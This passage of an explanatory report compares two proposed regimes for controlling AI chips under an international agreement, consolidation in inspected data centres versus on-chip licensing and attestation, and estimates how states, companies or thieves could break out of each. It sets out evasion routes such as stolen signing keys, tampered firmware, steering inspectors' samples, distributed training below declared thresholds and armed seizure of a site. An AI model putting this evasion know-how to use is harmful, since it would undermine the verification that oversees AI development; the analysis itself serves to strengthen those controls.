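# Seizing Consolidated AI Compute or Breaking On-Chip Controls: How Each Arrangement Would Fail

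## The two arrangements and who might break out of them

Governments that want to limit AI development need something they can count and inspect. Several detailed proposals choose AI chips, the specialised processors used to train and run large models, but they differ on how to control them. In a consolidated regime, nearly all AI chips are kept in declared sites, which are data centres that the parties to an agreement know about and their inspectors can enter. In a dispersed regime, the chips stay with their owners, and built-in controls limit or report their use. Neither regime exists in full. Each would also create something worth seizing, which in a consolidated regime is the chips themselves, gathered in a few known places, and in a dispersed regime is the authority to decide what everyone's chips may do.

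### Why limits on AI attach to chips

Training an AI model on data takes an enormous number of arithmetic operations, each called a FLOP, and the total measures the size of the training run. Models have improved partly because developers used more FLOP and partly because better algorithms got more out of each one. Algorithms are hard for inspectors to find because they fit on a laptop and can be copied for free. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) explains that AI chips are easier to track because they are expensive and specialised, frontier development takes thousands of them, and the supply chain is concentrated enough for outsiders to monitor new production.

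Scher and his co-authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group that wants to halt development of AI substantially smarter than humans. Their draft agreement of November 2025 would prohibit any training run above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. By the draft's estimates, the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24, so no developer could lawfully repeat either run.

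A limit on computing is only a proxy for a limit on capability. It becomes less effective as algorithms improve, because a training run of fixed size then yields a more capable model. The draft therefore also restricts some research into algorithms and lets the parties change the thresholds. Nobody knows how large a run must be to become dangerous, so Scher and colleagues set the thresholds low.

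### The consolidated regime

Under the MIRI draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition of states and be the first members of its governing council. Article V gives the parties 120 days to bring every cluster (a set of interconnected chips) above 16 H100-equivalents into declared sites. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip, so a faster chip counts as more than one.

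The figure of 16 comes out of the training thresholds. MIRI explains it in notes on an online version of the draft, at the website of the book If Anyone Builds It. The time a cluster needs for a training run is the size of the run divided by the cluster's effective speed:

time = FLOP in the run ÷ (number of chips × FLOP per second per chip × share of that speed achieved)

An H100 working in 8-bit arithmetic can perform about 1.98 × 10^15 FLOP a second, and MIRI assumes that a developer achieves half of that. Sixteen chips then deliver about 1.6 × 10^16 FLOP a second. They reach 10^22 FLOP in 7.3 days and 10^24 FLOP in two years. Someone with a small undeclared cluster could thus pass the monitored threshold in about a week, but would have to stay hidden for two years to reach the prohibited one. (At the same efficiency a site with 100,000 H100s would need less than three hours.)

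Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in mid-2025, so the threshold leaves nearly all hobbyists alone. Small clusters are also hard to find. MIRI thinks that sites with 100,000 chips are easy to locate, and that sites with 10,000 probably are too, because of their size and power draw. It is unsure about sites with 1,000 chips and expects those with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. The threshold is a compromise between what seems safe to leave alone and what inspectors could hope to find, and MIRI allows that it might have to fall to 8.

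Under consolidation in this sense, a large data centre could stay where it is and remain privately owned, provided that the domestic government and an international agency monitor it. Its owner could go on running older models or doing work unrelated to AI. Smaller clusters might have to move to a larger site, with the owners using their chips remotely, as customers of cloud companies already do.

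The 120 days look tight. According to MIRI, intelligence services could locate the large sites in days or weeks, but moving chips could take longer because the receiving sites might first have to build more capacity. The notes at If Anyone Builds It suggest that parties could instead declare sites in stages, with those above 100,000 H100-equivalents declared within 10 days, those above 10,000 in the next 30, and smaller sites later. Staging would match the pace at which inspectors could work, but it would also give a dishonest state more time to hide chips. To find undeclared chips, the draft relies on intelligence gathering, whistleblowers and challenge inspections, which another party can demand on suspicion.

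Once the chips are in declared sites, inspectors can monitor what they do or confirm that they are switched off. MIRI openly says that gathering the chips also makes them easier for the other parties to destroy if a state persists in violating the agreement. The draft does not require the sites to be away from cities, because MIRI thinks an enforcing state could probably shut down a data centre without much collateral damage.

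MIRI considered leaving the chips where they are but rejected the idea for now because the security features of current chips are too weak. It calls consolidation the only feasible option short of destroying existing chips. Controls that could withstand a competent state that would suffer badly if caught cheating might take two to five years to develop, and building new chips or refitting old ones would take more time. On this view, the dispersed regime could later replace the consolidated one.

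### The dispersed regime, followed through one chip

*Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, is the source of MIRI's estimate and one of the earlier full designs for on-chip control. Its central proposal is a security module, a hardened component on every high-performance data-centre chip. The module would block the chip from operating unless certain conditions held.

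Control begins in the factory with two linked numbers, a signing key and a public key. The signing key stays secret, and the company, state or other body that controls it is called the key holder. The public key is built permanently into the chip. It can be used to check signatures but not to produce them, so it is safe for every chip owner to have a copy.

When the owner switches the chip on, it first loads its firmware, the low-level software that starts the chip and controls what it will run. The key holder has signed the approved version by using the firmware and a signing key to compute a number that nobody without the key could produce. The chip checks this number against its public key. If anyone has changed even one character of the firmware, the check fails and the firmware does not run. A valid signature proves who approved the firmware but not that it works well, so a version with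 a serious flaw can still pass. CNAS therefore wants the module to require up-to-date firmware, so that owners must install a repair once one exists. Making chips stop accepting an old firmware version, a licence or a key is called revocation.

Once it is running, the chip can produce an attestation, a signed statement about its identity and the firmware it runs. Recent Nvidia chips already do this. According to Nvidia, software on the host computer collects measurements from the chip, which are signed using the chip's own certificate, derived from an Nvidia master credential. A remote Nvidia service then compares the measurements with reference values generated when Nvidia built the firmware, and returns a pass or a fail.

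A pass shows that the chip is genuine and its configuration intact, but not what the owner is computing. To check that, CNAS suggests using a trusted execution environment, a sealed-off part of a processor whose reports the user cannot fake. It could certify how much computation went into a training run, or which dataset was used, without exposing the data.

Nothing described so far would stop a properly configured chip from doing forbidden work. The operating licence is meant to do that. It is a signed, expiring permission without which a controlled chip stops or slows. The manufacturer or a regulator would issue a licence for each chip and renew it periodically. Suppose a licence lasts thirty days, and on the tenth day the regulator learns that smugglers have taken the chip abroad. If the regulator declines to renew the licence, the chip stops twenty days later, even if its new owner has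 cut every network connection. The regulator does not have to find the chip or send it a command, but the chip keeps working for those twenty days. An honest owner's chip would also stop if the key holder could not renew the licence, or chose not to.

Much of this technology is already in commercial use. On-chip mechanisms keep unauthorised applications off iPhones, and Google uses them to verify remotely that the chips in its data centres remain uncompromised. But companies do not typically design such products to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access to the hardware, and CNAS wants the mechanisms hardened before anyone relies on them to stop such an attacker. It also wants a way to track who owns each chip and, where necessary, inspections to check for tampering. A dispersed regime would therefore still need some inspectors, though fewer than a consolidated one.

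The fullest version of the idea is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025), the last part of a study for the British research funding agency ARIA, applies it to agreements between states. A FlexHEG device adds a guarantee processor to the AI chip, inside a secure enclosure that resists tampering. The processor produces verifiable claims about what the chip has done and will do. In one configuration, states could update the rules on the chips if several approvers agreed to each update. Updates would expire after a limited time, with a baseline set of rules as the fallback.

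The hard part is getting rival states to trust the same device. Existing commercial designs come from firms in a hurry, whose customers are poorly placed to judge security. Even an open design might hide a deliberate weakness. Aarne and Petrie cite long-standing speculation that America's National Security Agency weakened two encryption standards. One of their answers is for the states to design the device jointly and justify each choice to everyone's experts. Another is for two blocs to each build a guarantee processor to the same specification, with the device locking down whenever their outputs differed. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the scheme could still be viable even if such measures doubled the overhead, say from 5% to 10% of the cost.

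FlexHEGs would also require declarations. Aarne and Petrie want an international body to oversee production and keep a registry of chip factories, relevant chips and relevant data centres, so that nobody can secretly stockpile chips without the controls. The two regimes therefore overlap in practice, but FlexHEGs restrain through chips that will not run without permission, whereas the other regime relies on inspectors' access to buildings.

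### What exists in December 2026

No state has joined anything like the MIRI agreement, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for it does not exist. The dispersed regime is slightly further along, but only in its reporting component.

The main working tool is Fleet Intelligence, a monitoring service that Nvidia announced in December 2025. It was then an optional way for data-centre operators to monitor their chips' temperature, power use and errors. It can also indicate where the chips are. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would require "neoclouds" (cloud companies that specialise in AI computing) outside the United States to use the tool to verify the identity and location of their chips for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the American export-control office. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* adds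 that Nvidia has disclosed no enforcement procedure and no penalty for non-compliance.

Fleet Intelligence covers over 100,000 data-centre chips. That is roughly the number at a single site in the largest class MIRI describes, and Nvidia runs hundreds of thousands of chips in its own cloud service alone. The count also overstates coverage, because attestation works only on Nvidia's two latest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. The tool can monitor the previous generation, which includes the H100, but cannot attest it. It also cannot restrain any chip, because it only reads data and cannot change settings. When Nvidia presented the tool, it said its chips contain no kill switches and no hardware tracking.

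Congress is close to requiring some form of chip tracking. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025 to stop the smuggling of chips to China, is not yet law. In early December 2026, Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reported that the last lawmaker whose consent was needed had agreed to include it in the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. The act would direct the Commerce Department to require a location-tracking or inventory-monitoring mechanism for advanced chips sent abroad. Chipmakers would also have to notify the government if they suspected that chips had reached prohibited users, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*.

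How much the act would reveal depends on which mechanism the department chooses. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) examines the version that a House committee passed in March, which gave the department up to a year to impose the requirement and counted periodic on-site audits as a sufficient mechanism. Rehman disclaims legal expertise but fairly objects that an owner who can predict an audit can move the evidence before it. The alternative is a ping, a signal that a chip sends to disclose its position when it connects to a network. The news site Infobae reports that MIT Technology Review considers this the hardest option to evade.

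In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the chip-tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who cosponsors the act, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026) relays the interview in which he said this. The representatives never put it in writing, and Nvidia has not confirmed his account. Still, Nvidia's decision to impose Fleet Intelligence on foreign customers makes the claim of infeasibility harder to defend.

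Even at its strictest, the Chip Security Act would only show where chips are. It would not let anyone disable a chip that turned up in the wrong country. Infobae reports that Foster has announced a bill for next year that would go further by requiring licences to operate advanced processors, with each processor verifying its licence before it connects. This would be an operating licence like the one in the CNAS design.

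### Who might break out

Breakout means gaining the use of enough unrestricted compute to do what the agreement forbids before others can stop it. The people who might attempt it need not be enemies in the ordinary sense. CNAS follows computer security in using "adversary" for anyone who tries to get around a control, including a company that only wants to escape a regulation.

The greatest threat to the consolidated regime is the host, the state on whose territory a declared site stands. A host controls the local police and the site's power supply, and it can expel the inspectors. It can seize a site openly or practise diversion, which is secretly taking chips or computing time from a declared site for forbidden work. This is awkward for the MIRI draft, because the United States and China, where most frontier development takes place, would be both the chief hosts and the chief enforcers.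 Under a dispersed regime, chips seized by a host would still need valid licences, so the host would have to defeat the controls, obtain the key or stockpile chips that never had controls. Aarne and Petrie accordingly list a secret data centre full of tampered devices among the attacks that intelligence agencies should look for.

A government may also turn against its own legislature or companies. Suppose a president or ruling party takes control of the declared sites at home, without legal authority, and uses them against domestic opponents. Foreign inspectors might still count the same chips in the same buildings. Scher and colleagues concede that their agreement creates some pathways to authoritarian rule, though they believe the present course carries more of that risk. Under a dispersed regime, such a government could instead give orders to the key holder, which would be most useful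 where the key holder is a domestic company. The credentials behind Nvidia's attestation currently belong to Nvidia, which is subject to American law.

In the dispersed regime, the main worry is the key holder, whether it acts on orders or on its own account. It could approve firmware that frees its own chips from the rules, or stop renewing its rivals' licences. Aarne and Petrie reject one otherwise attractive scheme for the guarantee processor because of the second danger. In that scheme, each bloc would build the controls for the other's chips, and a bloc could plant flaws in the licence mechanism that let it restrict the other side's computing. Requiring several parties to sign together would reduce the danger. The consolidated regime hardly has this adversary, unless its inspectors come to rely on attestation instead of their own observations.

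Companies pose a smaller threat to declared sites, where both their own government and foreign inspectors are watching. They could instead use clusters that they never declare or that they assemble from loose chips. The version of the draft at If Anyone Builds It calls only for "reasonable effort" by states in monitoring sales of such chips. A company is better placed to break on-chip controls, since it owns the hardware and can keep it in its own building for years. How much that helps depends on how well the chip resists tampering and how much the company would lose if an inspector found signs of it.

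Finally, an outside thief has little to gain from stealing chips from a declared site. Thousands of chips are heavy, their absence would be noticed, and they need a large building and a great deal of electricity to be useful. A signing key, however, is a number that a thief can copy without removing the original, so the key holder may have no reason to suspect a theft.

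## Setting the test: speed, visibility and reversibility

A host that takes over a data centre and a thief who copies a signing key both end up with computing power that the agreement was supposed to withhold. An assessor can compare the two cases by asking how long the forbidden work would take, how likely others are to notice it in time, and how much they could put right afterwards.

### Speed

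The speed of a breakout depends on how long it takes to gain control of the chips and then to train the forbidden model on them:

breakout time = time to gain control + C ÷ (N × f)

The second part is the division that MIRI used to check its 16-chip threshold. C is the FLOP in the run, N is the number of chips freed from the limits, and f is the useful FLOP each chip performs per second, which is about 10^15 for an H100 under MIRI's assumptions.

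The table below gives only the training time for runs of three sizes. The smallest is 10^24 FLOP, the limit in the MIRI draft. The middle size, 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP, is the research group Epoch AI's estimate of the compute used to train OpenAI's GPT-5, cited in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026). The largest, 5 × 10^26 FLOP, was the biggest run for which Epoch had published an estimate by September 2025, and developers may well have exceeded it since.

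| Chips freed | 10^24 FLOP | 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP | 5 × 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 years | 131 years | 990 years |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 2.1 years | 16 years |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 76 days | 1.6 years |
| 100,000 | 2.8 hours | 7.6 days | 58 days |

Sixteen hidden chips could not feasibly complete a training run of GPT-5's size, but someone who gained all the chips at one of the largest sites could finish it in just over a week. These are minimum times because they assume a single run that works at the first attempt, whereas real developers also use computing power for experiments and failed runs. They also assume that all N chips are available from the start, which is more realistic for a seized building than for chips that someone has to free one at a time.

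A breakout time is informative only when compared with the time others need to detect the violation, decide what to do and act. Suppose they need a week to detect it, 30 days to decide and two weeks to act, for a total of 51 days. If the violator has 100,000 chips and starts training at once, they would stop a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP a week before it finished. A run of GPT-5's size would finish within a day of detection. For a run of 10^24 FLOP, no plausible response is quick enough. Scher and colleagues suggest that inspectors should be able to reach any large cluster within 12 hours from an international airport, but 100,000 chips could complete four such runs in that time.

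When a state needs a long time to gain control, others have longer to respond only if they can see it preparing. A state that works in secret for two years to defeat the controls on its chips has a long breakout time, but if nobody notices until the last week, the others have no more time to respond than they would after an overnight seizure.

The others might try to stay ahead of the violator by building more computing power of their own, instead of stopping it. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) considers a state outside the agreement that has acquired enough chips for a run at the permitted limit and is starting to build a data centre for them. To give members time to stay ahead, Finke recommends that any state wishing to withdraw give four months' notice, because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about that long. This is about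 twice the 58 days in the table. Members with chips in declared sites could respond sooner, since they would not have to build anything, but only by abandoning the limits themselves.

### What the formula leaves out

If a dangerous model is already in circulation, a violator doesn't have to train one, so C is zero and the training time in the table no longer matters. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) points out that a model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run, so the violator would need only a handful. Barnett, who also co-authored the MIRI draft, counts a model as dangerous if it could do catastrophic harm, could substantially help to develop a model that could, or could do either after being modified.

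The MIRI draft allows people to keep running existing models because its authors did not consider the models of 2025 catastrophically dangerous. That judgement needs to be revisited for each new generation of models. The draft does prohibit post-training (additional training of a finished model) above 10^23 FLOP on any model that predates the agreement. By the formula, 16 chips would reach that limit in 72 days and 100,000 chips in 17 minutes. Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models in mid-2025 trained with more than 10^24 FLOP. Developers have published the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of many of these, so anyone can download a copy and train it further.

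Algorithmic progress also shortens a breakout. Barnett reports estimates that the FLOP needed for a given capability falls threefold to sixtyfold each year. After a year of progress, a model that takes 58 days to train on 100,000 chips today would take 19 days at the low rate and less than one day at the high rate. A run that takes two years on 16 chips today would take eight months or twelve days. Rahman, who also works at MIRI, assumes that algorithms would improve by 50% a year even under the MIRI draft's restrictions on research. An assessor therefore has to date every breakout estimate and revise it as algorithms change.

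### Training on scattered chips

The formula adds up chips as if they were all in one building. In a modern data centre, chips constantly exchange results over connections of 400 gigabits a second or more, and until recently most people considered home internet connections far too slow for this. Distributed training reduces the need for communication by giving each group of chips its own copy of the model. The groups train separately on different data and only occasionally combine their results. According to Rahman, recent methods could in theory work at less than 100 megabits a second, a speed an ordinary household can get.

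This matters because the MIRI draft leaves clusters of up to 16 H100-equivalents alone. It forbids owners to link them for a joint training run, but the ban is only useful if somebody can detect a breach. Rahman built a simulator to estimate what a developer could achieve with clusters that all stay below the threshold. The copies of the model drift apart between exchanges, and averaging them loses part of what each has learned, so scattering the chips wastes some of their work and lowers f in the formula. At 100 megabits a second, reaching 10^25 FLOP costs about three times as much as at a single site.

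The simulator also needs a limit on how long anyone would go on training. If a run lasts too long, a rival who starts later with better chips, better algorithms and more money will overtake it. Epoch's researchers expressed this as a formula that Rahman adopts:

longest sensible run = 1 ÷ (growth of hardware + growth of software + growth of investment)

At current rates of growth, the longest worthwhile run is about four and a half months. For an agreement like MIRI's, Rahman assumes annual growth of 6% in hardware, 50% in software and 3% in investment. Converted to continuous rates, these add up to about 0.49 a year, which raises the limit to 740 days. Slowing everyone else down therefore has the side effect of making a long secret run more worthwhile.

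Within those 740 days, a developer could reach 10^24 FLOP with $1.6 million of hardware, 10^25 with $31 million and 10^26 with $3.8 billion. These totals account for the work lost through scattering, but not for the limited memory of small clusters, which forces the developer to choose a smaller model than would be ideal and train it for too long. A scattered run of 10^26 FLOP would therefore produce a model only about as good as one site could produce with 2 × 10^25. At 10^24 FLOP, the memory limit makes almost no difference.

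The smallest of the simulation's three results, 10^24 FLOP, is the one that breaks the MIRI limit. It is also the most credible, because it is only about twice the size of the largest published run that used these methods, which took 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP. The experiments behind the simulator's main estimates involved no more than 16 copies of a model, but Rahman extrapolates to as many as 250 times that number and acknowledges substantial uncertainty above 10^26 FLOP. Some assumptions also favour the evader, such as an ample supply of fresh training data and a willingness to risk discovery for two years.

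MIRI has responded by expanding its definition of the clusters that states must declare. The definition now also covers any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of high-speed memory, the amount in 16 H100s, even if its chips are slow. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) said in April that this change would nearly double an evader's costs and require five times as many sites. Rahman's full analysis, published in May, puts the extra cost at about 50%, but neither increase in cost would deter a determined state.

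MIRI places more hope in people, because a secret network would need technicians to visit tens of thousands of sites, and at least one of them would probably reveal it. That argument is persuasive for a frontier-size run, but it helps little at the bottom of the range, where $1.6 million buys only a few dozen chips that a handful of loyal employees could look after. For networks of that size, Rahman offers a better remedy, a register that accounts for nearly all chips, backed by chips that report their location or stop working without a licence. On-chip controls would therefore do more than inspectors against scattered training, provided that most chips had them.

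### Visibility

Foreign governments will know about a breakout the same day if soldiers expel the inspectors from a declared site. Other breakouts leave traces only in the chips, and inspectors cannot examine every chip. The inspectors' chance of detecting such a breakout depends on the share of chips they inspect, p, and the chance that an inspection recognises an altered chip, d.

Take a single altered chip. The inspectors find it only if they happen to select it and then recognise the change, which has a probability of p × d. They miss it with a probability of 1 − pd. If there are n altered chips, and each has the same independent chance of escaping, the inspectors miss all of them with a probability of (1 − pd)^n. The chance that they find at least one is therefore:

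1 − (1 − pd)^n

Suppose someone has altered 1,000 chips, and inspectors examine one chip in every 1,000 and always recognise a change. The formula gives their chance of finding at least one altered chip as 1 − 0.999^1,000, or 63%. At a site with 100,000 chips, they would have to examine only 100. With 3,000 altered chips the chance rises to 95%, and with 100 it falls to about 10%.

Poor recognition is as damaging as a small sample. If inspectors recognise only one altered chip in ten, the 63% also falls to about 10%, and they would have to examine ten times as many chips to make up for it. If d is zero, a larger sample does not help. A stolen signing key makes d zero for an inspector who relies on the signature, because firmware signed with the stolen key passes the same check as the official version.

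A violator who wants to finish sooner needs more altered chips, which makes inspectors more likely to find one. With 100 altered chips, a run of 10^24 FLOP takes 116 days, and a sample of one in 1,000 chips has a 10% chance of exposing it. With 10,000, the run takes 28 hours and the next inspection is practically certain to expose it, but that inspection may come too late. The MIRI draft requires states to update their registers of chips at least every 90 days. Someone with 1,000 altered chips could complete a run in 12 days, so if inspectors took samples at the same 90-day interval, the run would probably fall between two visits. The formula gives the chance of discovery but not its timing. Periodic sampling would therefore often uncover a breakout only after it had succeeded, and preventing one requires more or less continuous monitoring.

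The formula also holds only if the host can't influence which chips inspectors sample. If the host can steer inspectors away from a particular hall, p is zero for the chips inside it, whatever the average for the site. One suspicious chip also proves little, because the owner can call it faulty. The inspectors' governments may then spend weeks arguing over whether to believe the owner, and those weeks should be counted in the time to decide.

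### Reversibility

After a breakout, the other parties would want to regain control of the chips and undo whatever the violator did with them. The second task is usually much harder.

Chips need electricity and cooling, so governments can cut off power to a seized site. They can also negotiate its return or destroy it. A manufacturer can repair faulty firmware, and key holders can revoke a stolen key, though every affected chip must then receive the change. The difficulty of recovery depends largely on whether the chips are still in their expected locations. Barnett classifies the ways governments could lose control of AI by how hard they are to reverse, and treats subverted monitoring as reversible but losing track of existing chips as difficult to reverse. A state with enough political support can still recover chips hidden in a few facilities, but the loss may be permanent if they have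 spread widely.

A trained model is only data, and the weights of the leading open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Even if a violator agreed to delete a forbidden model, nobody could confirm that all the copies were gone. Ordinary training adds to the problem because developers spread copies of the weights over many chips and save numerous intermediate versions. Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem and considers the development of a dangerous model almost impossible to reverse. Advances in algorithms are also almost impossible to reverse, since researchers cannot unlearn a method.

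Stopping a run halfway does not restore the previous position either. A violator who keeps a saved version can resume from it later, with a smaller C than before. A host that loses a seized site after 40 of the 58 days would need only 18 more days on the same number of chips.

How reversible a breakout is depends heavily on when it ends. If the violator has only gained control of compute, the others can mostly repair the damage. Once a dangerous model exists, the others would have to monitor every cluster large enough to run it, checking what people run as well as what they train. Barnett thinks containment on this scale may be prohibitively difficult. Repair would then be far more demanding than the original regime, whichever regime had failed.

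Barnett's grades are one researcher's judgements, and Barnett concedes that nobody knows where the points of no return lie. But the distinction between chips and weights rests on the fact that data is easy to copy, not on the grades.

### How long a breakout should take

Nuclear negotiators have long designed agreements around breakout time. The Iran nuclear deal of 2015 aimed to keep Iran at least a year away from having enough enriched uranium for a bomb. Iran could continue some enrichment, but the deal limited its stocks and equipment so that other states would have time to notice an attempt to build a bomb and respond.

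A proposal from September 2026 would apply the same principle to a pause in AI development. It defines the dangerous level as AI that can improve itself without human help, or that enables attacks with biological weapons. The parties would set the limit far enough below that level that a skilled and well-funded team would need two or three years to get from one to the other. The aim is to give slow institutions one year to react, and the rest is a margin for error. If the parties permitted a more capable model, they could keep the gap by allowing each organisation fewer chips. If somebody leaked a better algorithm, they could lower the limit again.

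The analogy has weaknesses, some of them acknowledged in the proposal. A capable model can help build its successor, whereas half a bomb's worth of uranium does not help anyone enrich the other half, so the last part of an AI breakout may take much less time than the first. Iran also had no bomb when it signed, but large numbers of AI chips and strong models already exist. The proposed remedy is to destroy the weights of the strongest models to move everyone's starting point back. Barnett objects that nobody can verify such a deletion. A state that secretly kept a copy would have a shorter breakout time than its rivals believed, which is the error the margin is supposed to cover. Deletion also could not move the starting point back beyond the best models whose weights are already public.

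Breakout time can also shrink even when everyone complies. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries that have paused development, one six months behind the other. If the follower secretly resumes work, it advances partly through its own research and partly through ideas that spread from the leader. Those ideas close about a tenth of the remaining gap each month, so they contribute less as the gap narrows. The follower therefore needs 12 months to make up its six-month lag. Gan calls the time available for a response the response window.

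Meanwhile both countries keep installing chips. In Gan's model, computing power doubles every six months, but quadrupling it only doubles the pace of research. A secret programme that starts a year into the pause needs 8.61 months to catch up, and one that starts after two years needs 5.74. The gap between the two countries' AI models stays the same during the pause, so a government that watched only the gap would see no cause for concern.

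If monitoring produces m findings a month on average, the chance of at least one within a window of w months is 1 − e^(−mw). This is the inspectors' sampling formula in another form, with time in place of the number of chips. Keeping that chance the same as the window shrinks requires more findings a month, which costs more. Gan combines this with assumed values for what each country gains from cooperating or cheating, and finds that an agreement becomes too expensive to sustain once the window falls below 6.89 months, which happens 18.9 months into the pause.

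The date is much less certain than it looks. The six-month lag and 12-month catch-up time come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan says no evidence guides the values placed on survival and control. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement would last at least until month 31.8. If it cost twice as much, the agreement could not begin. A one-month delay in responding brings the date forward to month 14.8. A follower with as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, too soon for any agreement at the original cost of monitoring. Gan also treats overtaking the paused leader as decisive, although in the same model a leader that waited until the scheduled end of a 36-month pause would still be first to reach AI that surpasses human experts in every field.

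The direction of the result is more dependable, as long as the stock of chips keeps growing. It would keep growing under the MIRI draft, which allows production to continue under supervision. If a site doubled its chips every six months, the 58 days in the table would fall to 29 after six months and about 14 after a year. States could stop this decline by halting production. In a dispersed regime, they might also slow it by fitting new chips with stronger controls than the old ones, because the number of days depends on how many chips a violator could free.

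In Gan's model, monitoring can also deter a violation that it probably wouldn't catch. At the start of the pause, a 32% chance of discovery within the 12-month window is enough to make cheating not worthwhile. A government that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time. That is a poor standard for someone who fears a single successful breakout more than repeated attempts. Lowering that success rate to a tolerable level, say 10%, would require six times as much monitoring.

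Scher and colleagues raise an objection to their own plan. As long as AI chips exist, a country that decides to flout the agreement might succeed before anyone could stop it. If states dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, rebuilding might take a decade or more. Scher and colleagues are nonetheless optimistic that strong verification and the political will to enforce the agreement would be enough. They describe keeping the chips as a compromise that preserves the use of existing models and is more likely to be politically accepted.

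The reply does not dispute that breakout times would be short. It can hardly rely on interception for a run just above the limit. It has to rely partly on setting the limit well below the dangerous level, so that a violator would need a much larger run, or several, to do serious harm. It also relies on deterrence, since a state that expects to lose its data centres has less reason to start. The margin below the dangerous level shrinks as algorithms improve, and deterrence weakens if governments come to doubt one another's willingness to act.

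## Assessing open seizure of a declared site

An open seizure would test that willingness to act within hours. The host sends the inspectors away, takes legal or armed control of the site, persuades or replaces the people who run it, and starts the forbidden work. The host can hide little before that work starts, but the work itself is easy to hide because no outsider is left in the building.

### Shutting out the inspectors

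The MIRI draft would keep declared sites under continuous observation, through some mix of resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras and instruments that measure power, heat and network traffic. A host could expel the inspectors and disconnect the instruments in an afternoon. The other parties would notice at once but might not know how to interpret it, because the host could blame a fire, a cyberattack or a spy among the inspectors. Scher and colleagues give a party accused of a violation 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself.

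The suggestion that inspectors should be able to reach any large cluster within 12 hours would be of little use here, because it discourages remote sites but does not oblige a host to let inspectors in. A host must grant access within 24 hours once the executive council calls for a challenge inspection. But the council decides by consensus, and the United States and China would both sit on it, so either could veto an inspection of its own sites. With any other host, a party that first waited five days for an explanation might need six days in total to get a team inside.

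A state may lawfully leave the agreement with 12 months' notice, but before leaving it must place its large clusters under council-approved control or make them permanently unusable. A host that wants the chips for itself therefore has a strong reason to skip this procedure.

### Taking over the site

A government that has prepared the paperwork can take legal control of a business overnight. On 8 April 1952 President Truman ordered the seizure of most American steel mills to avert a strike, and his commerce secretary told the companies' presidents to keep running the mills for the government. The owner of a data centre could do little to stop police from seizing it, though a foreign owner would alert its own government immediately.

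Getting the computers to work for the host is harder. Foreign staff can leave, and their employer can withdraw software and remote support. Local technicians may know the power and cooling systems well but may never have managed a large training run, which needs constant attention. Meta reported in 2024 that training its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s was unexpectedly interrupted 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. At the same rate per chip, a site with 100,000 chips would have an interruption about every half hour.

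A lack of spare parts would matter less. About half of Meta's interruptions came from faulty chips or their memory. Even if each of those faults had destroyed a chip, Meta would have lost little more than 1% of its chips over the 54 days. An embargo on parts would therefore take years to wear down a seized site. Electricity is also unlikely to delay the host, which usually controls the grid. If the departing operator wiped its best models, the host could start from a published model or train from scratch. The training run would then take longer, but the takeover of the site would not.

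Inspectors could slow this step in advance. Training normally needs much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does, so the MIRI draft would let inspectors require slow connections at sites that only run models. A host that seized such a site would have to find and install faster connections before it could train efficiently. The draft also allows for the council to disable the chips remotely. This protection would rely on the same on-chip controls as a dispersed regime, so it would be only as strong as those controls.

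Once work started at the seized site, outsiders would know less than they did on the first day of the seizure. Satellites might show that the site was still giving off heat, but not whether its chips were running a permitted model or training a forbidden one.

### How long the takeover would take

The ranges below are judgements based on analogous cases, not measurements. They apply if each step begins when the previous one ends, although a well-prepared host could overlap some steps.

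| Step | Host's own people run the site | Foreign company runs the site |
|---|---|---|
| Exclude the inspectors | Under 1 day | Under 1 day |
| Take legal or armed control | Under 1 day | 1–14 days |
| Secure operators and software | 0–7 days | 7–90 days |
| Load code and data, and start | 1–14 days | 1–28 days |
| Total | About 1 day to 3 weeks | 9 days to over 4 months |

The low figures are based on cases like the steel seizure, where the managers stayed on, and assume that the host has its training code and data ready. The high total is based on the four months that Finke gives for the fastest construction of a frontier data centre. A host that takes over a working building with power and chips should rarely need much longer than a builder starting from an empty site. The 90 days for replacing foreign operators is the least certain figure. Sabotage by departing staff, or chips that would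 not run without a licence, could increase it greatly.

Who operates a site affects how much warning others get. If the host's own people operate it, training would take up most of the time in a large breakout. If foreigners operate it, the host might need longer to take over the site than the 58 days that 100,000 chips need for the largest training run considered earlier.

### Taking foreign-owned chips

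Operating terms vary widely among American-backed data centres in the Gulf. *U.S. AI Statecraft* (Chavez, 2025), written for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, compared four deals using terms public by October 2025. G42 is an AI company aligned with the United Arab Emirates government, and HUMAIN belongs to Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund.

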